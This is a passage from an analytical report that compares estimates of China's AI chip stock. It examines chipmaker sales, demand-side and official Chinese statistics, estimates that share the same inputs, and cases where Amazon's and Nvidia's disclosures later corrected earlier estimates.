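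The assumption about 2024 is the weak point. Cambricon sold more chips than it made that year, so some must have come from stock, and those could have been 590s. Some evidence supports the assumption, though. Cambricon's largest customer, probably ByteDance, accounted for 79% of its 2024 revenue, and independent reports say ByteDance bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s, or 80% of 25,000. Any error would also be small, because even if all 14,000 of the other chips sold in 2024 had been 590s, they would add less than 4,000 H100e.

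The number of chips a country declares also depends on whether it counts them when they are made or when they are sold. Cambricon's accounts show that it made about 10,000 more chips than it sold in 2025. A country that counted chips from the date of sale would leave those out.

ChinaTalk estimates that Cambricon has sold 170,000 AI chips to date. That is about 35,000 more than Epoch AI's combined figures for 2024 and 2025, and more than Cambricon's sales of all products in those two years. Chips sold before 2024 may explain some of the difference, which comes to about 9,000 H100e.

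The next table compares ChinaTalk's running totals with IDC's shipment figures for 2025, which Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* lists by company. IDC gives only percentages for Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar, so their numbers are approximate.

| Maker | Chips to date, ChinaTalk | H100e, ChinaTalk | Shipped in 2025, IDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1.25 million | 701,000 | 812,000 |
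| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 265,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 116,000 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 116,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | about 83,000 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 | about 50,000 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 | about 66,000 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,800 | |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 | |

Huawei's rivals made almost half of the chips in ChinaTalk's count but contributed less than a quarter of the computing power, so mistakes about them have a limited effect on the total. For example, IDC's figure for MetaX's shipments in 2025 is more than twice ChinaTalk's figure for the company's whole history, probably because several of ChinaTalk's figures for small companies stop in mid-2025. Adding the missing 41,000 chips would increase the domestic total by only about 10,000 H100e. ChinaTalk also leaves out Tsingmicro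 and Sunrise, which have each shipped at least 10,000 chips but have published no specifications.

Several of the smaller companies plan to sell shares to the public, and ChinaTalk expects their prospectuses to include more information about shipments. Huawei's figures will probably remain the main source of error in estimates of the number of chips.

### The domestic total

ChinaTalk's domestic total of 904,000 H100e (560,000 to 1.1 million) uses Epoch AI's numbers for Huawei. The following totals substitute other estimates for the 2025 part only and keep ChinaTalk's conversion rates.

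| Estimate of Huawei's output in 2025 | Domestic total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, if all 200,000 were 910Cs | 530,000 |
| Bernstein | 763,000 |
| Epoch AI, as ChinaTalk uses it | 904,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 928,000 |

The Commerce Department's figure gives a total just below the bottom of ChinaTalk's interval. The shortfall seems reasonable if the department left out chips made with TSMC dies, because those chips are in China regardless of who made their parts. Bernstein's and SemiAnalysis's estimates both fall well inside the interval, even before allowing for the disputed speeds of Huawei's chips.

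ChinaTalk considers this total more reliable than its estimates for smuggling and for computing rented abroad because, it says, the numbers come from company reports. Cambricon's do, but Huawei's, which make up more than three-quarters of the total, come from analysts. If Epoch AI is right about 2026, Huawei alone will nearly double the total by the end of the year.

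## Checking the total from above: workloads and official figures

Adding up legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production misses any source of chips that nobody has thought to count. Two other methods start from a total, and either could in principle expose a large error in the shipment counts. Corvino's demand-side estimate for ChinaTalk works backwards from the computing that China's AI industry does, and the Chinese government publishes a figure for the country's AI computing power.

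### From workloads to chips

Corvino first estimates that China would need 237,000 H100e to run its models if every chip were busy all the time. Business use is the largest category, at 50,000, and he has to guess much of that figure. OpenAI has disclosed that about 200 organisations each use more than 1 trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. Those minimums add up to about 290 trillion tokens a year, which would keep 41,000 H100s busy if each handled 0.8 million tokens an hour. Corvino then adds other American companies, mostly based on his impression of how well their business products are doing, and assumes that Chinese demand is 40% of the US total. His figure of 50,000 for China therefore implies a US total of 125,000 H100e, only a third of which comes from OpenAI's figures.

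He gets from 237,000 to a national stock in four steps.

1. Divide by 55%, his estimate of how many of the chips installed for running models are processing requests at a given moment. The others are idle overnight, waiting for data from memory or held back for surges in traffic. This gives 431,000 H100e.
2. Estimate the chips needed for training. Corvino starts from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for training its V3 model and adds 50%, because he thinks Chinese companies understate their computing. He then estimates how many training runs large companies, smaller ones and state bodies carry out, and arrives at 298 million H100e-hours a year. If a training chip works four months a year at 80% utilisation, it supplies 2,336 hours, so the work requires about 128,000 H100e.
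3. Add the two, for about 558,000 H100e. Corvino considers this the fewest chips that could do the work.
4. Divide by 20%, his estimate of how many of all the chips China has ever bought are doing anything at a given moment. This gives 2.8 million.

Dividing 558,000 by 20% allows for idle chips twice. If 20% of all chips are active, only the active chips should be divided by 20%, but the 558,000 includes many idle ones. Corvino added 194,000 to cover quiet hours and spare capacity, and most of the 128,000 training chips are idle between runs at any given moment. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, 298 million hours of training keep only about 34,000 H100e busy on average. Adding the 237,000 that run models gives 271,000 active chips, and dividing that by 20% gives a total stock of about 1.4 million.

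| Share of all chips active | Corvino's calculation (558,000 ÷ share) | Active chips only (271,000 ÷ share) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

Corvino's 2.8 million would be right if just under 10% of the chips were active, slightly below the bottom of his range. It would also be right if 20% meant the share of chips that China has installed and put into service. But then 2.2 million H100e would be in transit, in reserve or awaiting installation. Smugglers and Huawei together supplied about 840,000 H100e in all of 2025, well under half that amount.

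The published range of 1.9 million to 5.6 million is also too narrow, because it varies only the 20%. Corvino thinks the 55% could be from 40% to 70%, and varying both percentages gives 1.6 million to 7.2 million. The calculation also magnifies errors in the workloads. Each H100e of work running models adds about nine to his final total, so the 45,000 he allows for surveillance, military and industrial systems account for 409,000 of the 2.8 million. He says he is least confident about this workload.

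Corvino also converts tokens into chips inconsistently. He assigns about 1,000 H100e to 300 million casual users who each use 1,000 tokens a day, which is 12.5 million tokens per chip-hour, about 16 times the rate he uses for businesses. Some difference is reasonable, since casual users may get smaller models, but the choice of rate can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. In July 2026 a spokesperson for China's National Bureau of Statistics put the country's daily use at several hundred trillion tokens, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. If that means 300 trillion, China would need 15.6 million H100e at Corvino's business rate and 1 million at his casual rate. Nobody thinks China has close to 15.6 million, so most of these tokens must take far less computing than he assumes for businesses.

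### Why the two figures of 2.8 million match

ChinaTalk's later article *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes the supply-side and demand-side estimates as having "converged" on 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e. This agreement is weak support for either estimate. If Corvino had chosen 18% instead of 20%, his total would have been 3.1 million, and 23% would have given 2.4 million. He based the 20% on conversations and other people's estimates, and no measurement rules out the alternatives. ChinaTalk claims only that the totals are right to within an order of magnitude.

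The match also can't be used to check the in-country estimate of 1.8 million, because the supply-side total includes about 1 million H100e abroad. The in-country estimate would be about a million too low if all of Corvino's 2.8 million were in China, and too high if the corrected 1.4 million were right.

Corvino hoped an estimate of demand would help show how much computing Chinese companies rent abroad. But subtracting the 1.8 million in China from his published range leaves between 100,000 and 3.8 million, which is too wide to be much help.

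His minimum of 558,000 is probably more useful for checking a declaration than his total is, because it doesn't depend on the 20%. A government that declared 300,000 H100e would have trouble explaining how its companies served their users. But the minimum is based on guesses about workloads, and some of the work runs on chips in Malaysia and elsewhere.

### The official series

A reader of ChinaTalk's supply-side article asked whether a Chinese government figure of 1,590,000 PFLOPS (1,590 EFLOPS) of AI computing power at the end of 2025 would change the estimate. The figure comes from the National Data Administration, which oversees China's data infrastructure, and also appears in the agency's annual report, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).

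The agency's head announced a total of 780 EFLOPS in August 2025 (Xinhua, *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally*, 2025). The total had reached 2,450 EFLOPS by the end of July 2026, according to *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026), a dispatch from the state news agency Xinhua.

The industry ministry publishes its own series. Its total was 788 EFLOPS at the end of June 2025 (Gu's *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (2025)), close to the data agency's figure from that summer. The total was 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March 2026 (Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026)), and the latest, for the end of September, is 2,592 EFLOPS (WAM's *China’s digital industry revenue rises 14.8%* (2026)).

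Official bodies don't always agree. The ministry reported 2,185 EFLOPS for the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). The director of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2,400 for the same date (Internet Info Agency, 2026). The difference equals about 217,000 H100e, almost as much as the capacity of all the H20s that China bought legally.

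### The 90 EFLOPS of 2024

The ministry's earlier figures were far lower. It reported 280 EFLOPS of total computing power for the end of 2024, including 90 for AI, according to China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025). Six months later it reported 788 EFLOPS for AI alone. China can't have installed nearly eight times its existing AI computing power in half a year.

The most likely explanation is that the ministry switched from counting 32-bit calculations to counting 16-bit ones, although China Daily doesn't give the number format behind the 90. An H100 is about 15 times faster at 16 bits than at 32, and an H20 about three times faster, so a mix of chips could easily average eight times faster. IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur put China's AI computing power in 2024 at 725.3 EFLOPS, according to a news report by 谷. That is eight times the ministry's figure for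 the same year and is consistent with the ministry's next figure.

A change in which machines the ministry counted could explain part of the increase, but probably not all of it. In its *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025), the state research institute CAICT put China's total computing power for 2023 at 230 EFLOPS by counting data centres and at 435 EFLOPS by counting the servers and other devices shipped over about six years. Switching from the first method to the second would nearly double a total, which is far short of an eightfold rise.

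The Star reported that the ministry's 1,882 EFLOPS was more than 6,000 times the Chinese computing power on the Top500 list of supercomputers. Number formats also explain part of this gap. The Top500 uses a more demanding format, in which the ministry's total would be roughly 120 to 230 EFLOPS, still about 400 to 700 times the listed amount. But China has stopped submitting its most advanced machines to the list, so the comparison doesn't show that any chips are missing from the official total.

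### Converting the totals into chips

The data agency's figures for the end of 2025 and July 2026 are for 16-bit calculations. 高 and 向 state this for July, and 高 (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, states it for the end of 2025. An H100 performs about 0.99 PFLOPS at 16 bits, so one PFLOPS is almost exactly one H100e. The table converts the other totals the same way, assuming they use the same format.

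| Date | Published by | EFLOPS | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | Industry ministry | 788 | 0.80 million |
| August 2025 (announced) | National Data Administration | 780 | 0.79 million |
| End of 2025 | National Data Administration | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| End of March 2026 | Industry ministry | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| End of June 2026 | Industry ministry | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
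| End of June 2026 | National Institute of Data Development | 2,400 | 2.43 million |
| End of July 2026 | National Data Administration | 2,450 | 2.48 million |
| End of September 2026 | Industry ministry | 2,592 | 2.62 million |

An analyst who mistook the format for 8-bit would convert the 1,590 EFLOPS into only 0.8 million H100e. The result would also be 0.8 million if data centres had reported the doubled speeds that manufacturers advertise instead of dense speeds. The announcements don't mention which speeds the agency accepts.

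If the official total of 1.61 million H100e is right, it is 11% below ChinaTalk's in-country total for the same date and about 15% below the 1.9 million implied by Epoch AI. Smuggled chips missing from the official count may not explain the gap, because the official total is already 250,000 to 400,000 higher than legal imports and domestic production combined, which come to about 1.36 million in ChinaTalk's estimate and about 1.2 million in Epoch AI's. If those estimates are right, the official total must include something else.

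Smuggled chips could fill the gap, and so could weaker Nvidia cards that the other estimates exclude. IDC's count of 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in 2025 probably includes about 1.5 million of these weaker cards, which would add 150,000 H100e if each were a tenth as fast as an H100. China may also have made more chips than ChinaTalk estimates. At the top of ChinaTalk's intervals, legal imports and domestic production would total 1.67 million, enough to match the official figure without smuggled chips.

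The official total also rose surprisingly fast in the second half of 2025. The increase from 780 to 1,590 EFLOPS equals about 820,000 H100e, nearly as much as the estimates for smuggling and Huawei's production for the whole year. Nvidia sold almost no H20s to China in those months. Data centres may have been installing chips they had bought earlier, or the agency may have started counting sites it had previously missed. If it had missed sites, the 780 EFLOPS figure was too low, and part of the increase isn't new hardware.

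Growth in 2026 is easier to explain. From the end of 2025 to the end of July, the total rose by about 124,000 H100e a month. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei works out to about 73,000 a month, and smuggling at its estimated 2025 rate would add 40,000. Smaller Chinese chipmakers and a few H200s could supply most of the rest. This check is rough because nobody has published an estimate of smuggling in 2026, and Huawei expected to ship many of its new chips late in the year.

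IDC and Inspur publish the closest private equivalent of the official figure. Global Times reports that in September 2026 they projected 2,576.5 EFLOPS for the year, up 87.9% from 2025. That implies about 1,371 EFLOPS for 2025, or 1.39 million H100e at 16 bits, 14% below the official total. Their forecast for 2025, published early that year, was only 1,037 EFLOPS.

### What the official count may include or omit

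Reports of the official totals don't explain most of the rules used to produce them. 高 and 向 report that the data agency's national monitoring platform covered 1,450 of the 2,450 EFLOPS in July 2026. The figure for the other 1,000 EFLOPS, equivalent to about a million H100s, presumably comes from companies' and local governments' own reports.

The announcements don't mention smuggled chips. Selling them is legal inside China, so a data centre has no obvious reason to hide them from the government, though it might worry about exposing its suppliers. Because the agency publishes computing power and not chip models, it could count smuggled chips without revealing them.

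CAICT found that the workload of AI data centres varied widely and that sites led by local governments or state-owned companies most needed to become more useful (*人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*, 2025). A stock estimate should still include the chips at underused sites. The annual report describes its 13.73 million server racks as "in use", but it is unclear whether the 1,590 EFLOPS figure is also limited to capacity in use, or whether a rack with idle chips would count as in use.

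The ministry's 71.4% utilisation rate for June 2026 is the share of racks in use across all computing facilities, including those without AI chips, according to *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), on a Chinese government website. A rack can also be full of idle chips, so the rate doesn't show how busy the AI chips are. If 71.4% of AI chips were active, Corvino's 271,000 H100e of work would require a stock of only 380,000 H100e, less than a quarter of the official total for the end of 2025.

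The official total may leave out military chips, but the evidence for this is weak. CCPIT says the monitoring platform supports the economy, scientific research and government services, and doesn't mention the armed forces. However, the agency also counts computing power outside the platform. ChinaTalk notes that military use of AI leaves almost no public trace, so the demand-side estimate can't account for military chips either.

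**Rated and working capacity.** The official totals are probably sums of the speeds on chips' specification sheets. If Huawei's 910Cs reached only 80% of their rated speed, their working capacity would be about 400,000 H100e rather than ChinaTalk's 499,000, but the official totals wouldn't change. They also wouldn't fall when a chip broke down unless the operator reported the failure.

The official total of 1,590 EFLOPS could represent 1.6 million H100s, 2 million 910Cs or more than 10 million H20s, because it measures computing power rather than the number of chips. The announcements give only enough information to calculate a minimum count. By mid-2026, China had 52 AI facilities with more than 10,000 accelerators each, or at least 520,000 in all.

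China publishes these totals as economic statistics and has not declared its chips under any agreement, so other governments have no right to inspect the sites behind them, and China breaks no promise if it leaves chips out. The ministry wants to reach 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), which gives officials a reason to count generously. If China accepted a limit on its chips, it would instead have a reason to count as few as possible. If it then declared only 1 million H100e for the end of 2025, inspectors could ask why its own statistics had shown 1.6 million, but China could answer that the statistics included weaker chips that the agreement didn't cover.

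## Sources and assumptions the estimates share

ChinaTalk and Epoch AI put the stock inside China at about 1.8 million and 1.9 million H100e. The closeness of these totals is weaker evidence that both are roughly right than it would be if they had worked separately, because ChinaTalk took its figures for legal imports and Huawei's chips from Epoch AI. It took its figure for chips smuggled in 2024 from Grunewald and Fist's paper for CNAS. Together, these figures add up to 1.3 million H100e, or 72% of ChinaTalk's total. ChinaTalk made its own estimates only for the chips smuggled in 2025 and for Huawei's smaller Chinese rivals.

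### Who borrowed from whom

Epoch AI borrowed too, and much of the evidence on smuggling goes back to a few newspaper investigations.

| Estimate | Borrowed input | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, legal imports | 460,000 H100e | Epoch AI |
| ChinaTalk, Huawei's chips | 701,000 H100e | Epoch AI |
| ChinaTalk, smuggling in 2024 | 140,000 chips | Grunewald and Fist |
| ChinaTalk, smuggling in 2025 | Supermicro case; over $1 billion of sales in a few months | US indictment; Financial Times |
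| Epoch AI, resale model | Number of sellers in 2024; sales per seller | Grunewald and Fist |
| Epoch AI, resale model for 2025 | Larger sales while the H20 was off the market | Financial Times |
| Epoch AI, diversion model | Supermicro and Megaspeed cases | US indictment; Bloomberg |
| Epoch AI, Huawei in 2025 | About 600,000 Ascend 910Cs | Patel and colleagues |
| Grunewald and Fist | About 70 sellers; deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips | Wall Street Journal; New York Times; The Information |

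The totals of 1.8 million and 1.9 million are close partly by luck. ChinaTalk's figures for legal and domestic chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei add up to 1.16 million H100e, almost the same as the 1.2 million that Epoch AI's smuggling report implies, because both come from Epoch AI's data. ChinaTalk then adds 204,000 for smaller Chinese chipmakers. Epoch AI seems to leave these out, since its category for China covered only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips when it introduced its data on chip owners. But Epoch AI counts 211,000 more smuggled H100e, which happens to offset the omission. With the smaller chipmakers included, Epoch AI's total would be about 2.1 million.

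All three smuggling estimates depend on the Wall Street Journal's count of about 70 distributors. If those distributors were really 35 businesses with two shops each, Grunewald and Fist's median for 2024 would fall from about 140,000 chips to 70,000, ChinaTalk's total would fall by 70,000 H100e, and the 2024 part of Epoch AI's resale model would halve. Grunewald and Fist found a similar number of sellers in their own search of Chinese websites, but they too could have counted a business with several online shops more than once.

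Epoch AI's two smuggling models also share evidence. The resale model uses Grunewald and Fist's range for sales per seller, which reflects three large deals that journalists reported. The diversion model's cases appear to include the same deals.

The researchers also know one another's work. Epoch AI thanks Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria for feedback on its smuggling report. Such feedback helps catch mistakes, but reviewers are less likely to question an assumption they also make.

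Press coverage can make one estimate look like several. Quartz repeats the CNAS range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* cites Grunewald's estimate that smuggled chips made up 10% to 50% of China's capacity for training models. Neither article adds a separate estimate. The CNAS paper that Grunewald co-wrote gives a different range, 1% to 40%, for the training capacity China acquired in 2024.

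### Assumptions in common

The estimates would also be wrong in the same direction if one of their common assumptions failed.

| Assumption | Effect on the estimates if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Undetected smuggling resembles detected smuggling | Too low if the best-hidden schemes are larger; too high if investigators have already found the biggest |
| Most smuggled chips pass through sellers that journalists can find | Too low |
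| Nvidia's billing data locate the buyer | Too low if Chinese companies pay through other countries; too high if they pay for chips installed abroad |
| Huawei's chips stay in China | Too high |
| Chips that China bought still work | Too high |

**Undetected smuggling.** Investigators mostly find schemes that leave a paper trail, and investigations can take years. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical proposal for preventing chip trafficking, describes a case in which Los Angeles prosecutors charged two people in August 2025 over exports that allegedly began in October 2022. In that case and others, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records. A Chinese state agency with its own shell companies might leave few such records and would have no reason to advertise, so all three estimates could miss it. Grunewald and Fist expect that they underestimated the difficulties of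 large-scale smuggling because they concentrated on how it could succeed, which would make their estimate too high.

Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers or brokers, partly because every known diversion case involved middlemen. That evidence is weak, since schemes without middlemen are harder to discover. The estimate could also be too low by much more than it could be too high. If every chip passed through a seller or broker, the total for 2024 would fall only from 144,000 chips to 118,000, but if the share were 41%, it would double to 288,000.

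The Economist reports that China's share of Nvidia's revenue, measured by billing country, fell from about 22% before the 2022 controls to 13%, while Singapore's more than doubled to nearly 18%. Grunewald and Fist doubt that Singapore and its neighbours needed so many chips, because Southeast Asia had only 300 new AI companies between 2013 and 2024, compared with Germany's 394. Analysts therefore don't trust the billing country for Singapore, though they do for China. If Chinese companies paid for a tenth of their legal purchases through other countries, China's legal Nvidia imports would be about 489,000 H100e instead of 440,000.

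The last two assumptions probably matter less for the end of 2025. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers because it has no evidence of significant sales abroad, and ChinaTalk uses the same chip counts. Most of the chips were also still new.

### How much correlated errors matter

Averaging several estimates normally reduces the error, because some are too high and others too low. It helps much less when they share the same mistakes. Suppose there are n estimates, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of σ, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. The typical error of the average is:

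σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

The table applies this to three estimates, with the last column assuming that σ is 300,000 H100e.

| Correlation (ρ) | Error of the average | Example in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58σ | 173,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.82σ | 245,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.93σ | 279,000 |
| 1 | σ | 300,000 |

If the estimates' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging three estimates is only slightly more accurate than using one. Adding more of the same kind would barely help, because the error of the average can't fall below 0.89σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single estimate's error.

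Correlated estimates also agree more closely, whether or not they are right. The typical difference between two estimates is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). In the same example, this is 424,000 H100e for two uncorrelated estimates but only 190,000 for two with a correlation of 0.8. An analyst who judged the published totals' accuracy by how closely they agree would therefore be too confident.

Nobody has measured the correlation between the estimates of China's stock. It must be close to 1 for legal imports and Huawei's chips, where ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's figures. It is probably lower for smuggling in 2025, because ChinaTalk ran its own simulation, though partly from the same reports. The match between ChinaTalk's supply-side and demand-side totals has a different weakness, since it depends on Corvino's choice of 20% for the share of chips in use.

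### What the intervals leave out

The published 90% intervals mainly reflect the estimators' judgement about each input. Grunewald and Fist, for example, assumed that the true number of sellers could be half or double the number journalists had found. Epoch AI found evidence that Nvidia's GB200, a version of the B200, costs $35,000 to $40,000, but used a range of $33,000 to $42,000, which it calls a "somewhat unprincipled widening". Widening the range was sensible, but the evidence doesn't determine by how much.

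A simulation varies the inputs but not the model. If the model is wrong, the true number can lie far outside the simulated interval even when every input is reasonable. Grunewald and Fist partly allowed for this by giving a 5% chance that their whole framework was wrong and spreading that probability over many possible outcomes. Neither ChinaTalk nor Epoch AI describes a similar allowance in its smuggling estimate.

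Even a small chance that the model is wrong makes a 90% interval less reliable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an estimate omits a channel large enough to put the true number above the interval. The interval then has an 81% chance of containing the true number (90% of 90%).

Huawei's secret supply of dies from TSMC was one such channel. Widening the range for SMIC's yields would have been the wrong way to account for it.

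Gaming cards are a smaller gap. Epoch AI excludes them from its counts, although it notes that some people use them for AI. According to *5G CATS*, the indictment of Earthmade's owner covers servers with Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming cards as well as A100s and H100s. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a tender in which Shanghai Maritime University sought ten RTX 4090s and two A800s to control a container terminal remotely. If a declaration had to include gaming cards, an outside estimate that left them out would be too low.

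### What independent evidence would look like

An estimate would be independent of the others only if a mistake in a newspaper report or in Nvidia's accounts could not affect it too.

**Chip locations.** Grunewald and Fist propose software that would let owners prove their chips are not in China. They also drafted a US rule under which owners who moved or sold more than 100 chips in three months would report the serial numbers. By October 2025, Nvidia had sold about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China. If owners could prove the location of 95% of them, at most 350,000 could have been smuggled, and that figure would include chips that were broken, in storage or owned by companies that refused to take part. Calculating this limit would not require a detection rate, but it would assume that smugglers could not fake a location.

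*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues for tracking chips from production onwards and monitoring resales, instead of searching for data centres. A government could probably hide a site with 5,000 H100s, which needs only about 6 megawatts of power. TSMC's records could help outsiders count American chips, but counting Huawei's chips this way would require access to SMIC. The method therefore suits inspectors working under an agreement better than outsiders making estimates before one exists.

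**Buyers' records.** C4ADS (September 2026) combined Chinese government records with corporate data and trade data from Southeast Asia. It found few chips, but its evidence doesn't depend on what smugglers tell journalists. Quartz reports that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. That figure is similar to Grunewald and Fist's median for 2024 and concerns buyers instead of sellers, but the companies may not have obtained all the chips.

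Data on buyers' purchases can also help check estimates of legal imports. The investment firm High-Flyer had acquired more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, according to a Financial Times report cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. That is about 5% of the 198,000 A100s in ChinaTalk's count. Adding up all the large buyers' purchases would test ChinaTalk's count without using Nvidia's revenue.

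Malaysian and Chinese customs figures differ by an amount that Epoch AI considers consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This gap is the most independent large-scale evidence published so far, but it covers only one route, and converting dollars into a number of chips still requires a price per chip.

Analysts could also estimate the detection rate with a method that ecologists use to count animals. They would compare the schemes that journalists found with those that prosecutors found and count the overlap. Suppose journalists found 10 schemes, prosecutors found 12, and 4 were on both lists. Prosecutors would have found 40% of the journalists' schemes. If prosecutors found the same share of all schemes, there would be 30 in total. But journalists and prosecutors follow up on each other's discoveries, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low.

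### The case for the estimators

The estimators disclose their borrowing, so readers can trace it. ChinaTalk, Epoch AI, and Grunewald and Fist all publish code, so anyone who disagrees with an input can change it and see the effect. Epoch AI also warns that it relies heavily on the public part of analysts' research, and that its work is no substitute for proprietary research.

The estimates also change after publication. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 smuggling after news of the Supermicro case. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had added about 1 million H100e, or 5%, to the worldwide total in its data on chip owners. Two weeks later, it added smuggled chips to the same dataset.

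Some borrowing is also unavoidable, because Nvidia has only one set of accounts and a second analyst starting from scratch would have to use them too. Replacing a good shared input with a poor independent one could make the average of the estimates less accurate. By the formula above, averaging three uncorrelated estimates gives a smaller error than averaging three with a correlation of 0.8 only if the uncorrelated estimates' individual errors are less than about 1.6 times as large. Corvino's demand-side estimate borrows little from the others, but its error is probably well above that limit.

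## Estimates that later evidence corrected

Analysts can measure the error in an estimate only after someone publishes a better number. Amazon and Nvidia have disclosed chip totals that Epoch AI also estimated. Other estimates changed because the estimators found their own mistakes or prosecutors revealed a new smuggling scheme. None of these cases provides a full count for China, but several test methods that analysts also use there.

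### Amazon's Trainium2

In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2s, its main AI chips at the time, by the end of 2025. On 5 February, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed". The estimate was almost 80% too high, and Amazon's figure was well below the range of 2 million to 3 million that Epoch AI had considered plausible.

You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, explain how Epoch AI arrived at 2.5 million.

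1. Count the chips at two data-centre sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested about 1.3 million.
2. Estimate what share of all Trainium2s these sites held. The authors chose about half, to leave room for Anthropic's older chips elsewhere and for Amazon's own use.
3. Divide 1.3 million by one half, which gives 2.6 million, and round to 2.5 million.

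Both inputs, the number of chips at the two sites and their share of the total, seem to have been wrong. Epoch AI later lowered its estimate for the two sites to about 1.03 million chips, which is 74% of the disclosed total. Assuming a share of 50% instead of 74% made the result about 1.5 times what it should have been, and overestimating the chips at the two sites raised it by another quarter.

The site count included chips that Amazon only planned to install. Amazon had confirmed nearly 500,000 chips in Indiana by October 2025 and intended to have a million there by the end of the year. You et al. counted the full million, reasoning that Amazon must already have obtained the chips it was about to install. Epoch AI's later figure for that site is 714,000.

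Even the lower site counts may be too high. In its revised timeline, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon had received about 750,000 Trainium2s by the middle of 2025, but it also estimates that there were 750,000 at the two sites by then. That leaves none for Amazon or for Anthropic's older capacity. Converge Digest's *Amazon Q4 Highlights Accelerating AWS Infrastructure Spending* still described Project Rainier, Amazon's name for the Anthropic project, as a cluster of 500,000 chips, though it may have been repeating an old figure.

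A forecast that You and colleagues thought was too low turned out to be much closer. In early 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley used the packaging capacity that TSMC had set aside for Amazon to predict that about 1.1 million Trainium2s would be produced that year. You and colleagues doubted this because the two sites alone appeared to hold more. Epoch AI now puts deliveries in 2025 at about 1.1 million.

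Amazon had reported more than a million Trainium2s in production in December 2025, according to *Amazon's Trainium2 Chip Hits Multi-Billion Dollar Revenue Run Rate* (2025), but that was consistent with either total. The February figure is also a minimum, since Amazon's chief executive said "over 1.4 million" on the earnings call, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. Epoch AI suggests an uncertainty of about 10%, because it is unclear exactly what "landed" means and the announcement came five weeks after the end of the year. Even if the true total were 10% above 1.4 million, the first estimate would still be more than 60% too high.

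Epoch AI switched to Amazon's number on 23 March (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026). It also published a new version of the site-based model, which gives 1.9 million with a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. This interval includes 1.4 million, but Epoch AI published it after Amazon's disclosure, so it isn't a fair test of the method.

The mistake hardly affected worldwide totals. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a total of 15 million H100e in Epoch AI's January data. The 1.1 million extra chips equaled about 730,000 H100e, or roughly 5% of that total.

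### Nvidia's worldwide totals

In October 2025 Jensen Huang disclosed how many Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold outside China. Epoch AI compared these numbers with its revenue-based estimates.

| Generation | Epoch AI | Nvidia | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

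The combined total is close mainly because the two errors partly cancel out. They cancel less when measured in computing power. If each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100e, Epoch AI's total is about 7% too low.

Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted dies, as a note in small print explained. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) and TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) both repeated the figure without that explanation. A reader who compared the 6 million with Epoch AI's 2.54 million would wrongly conclude that the revenue method had missed 58% of the chips.

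The same confusion affects Nvidia's forecast of 20 million units for Blackwell and its successor, Rubin. The units are dies, and each of these chips has two, so the forecast is for 10 million chips. That is 2.5 times the 4 million Hoppers, which have one die each, not five times. CRN also misprinted the number of Hoppers as four billion.

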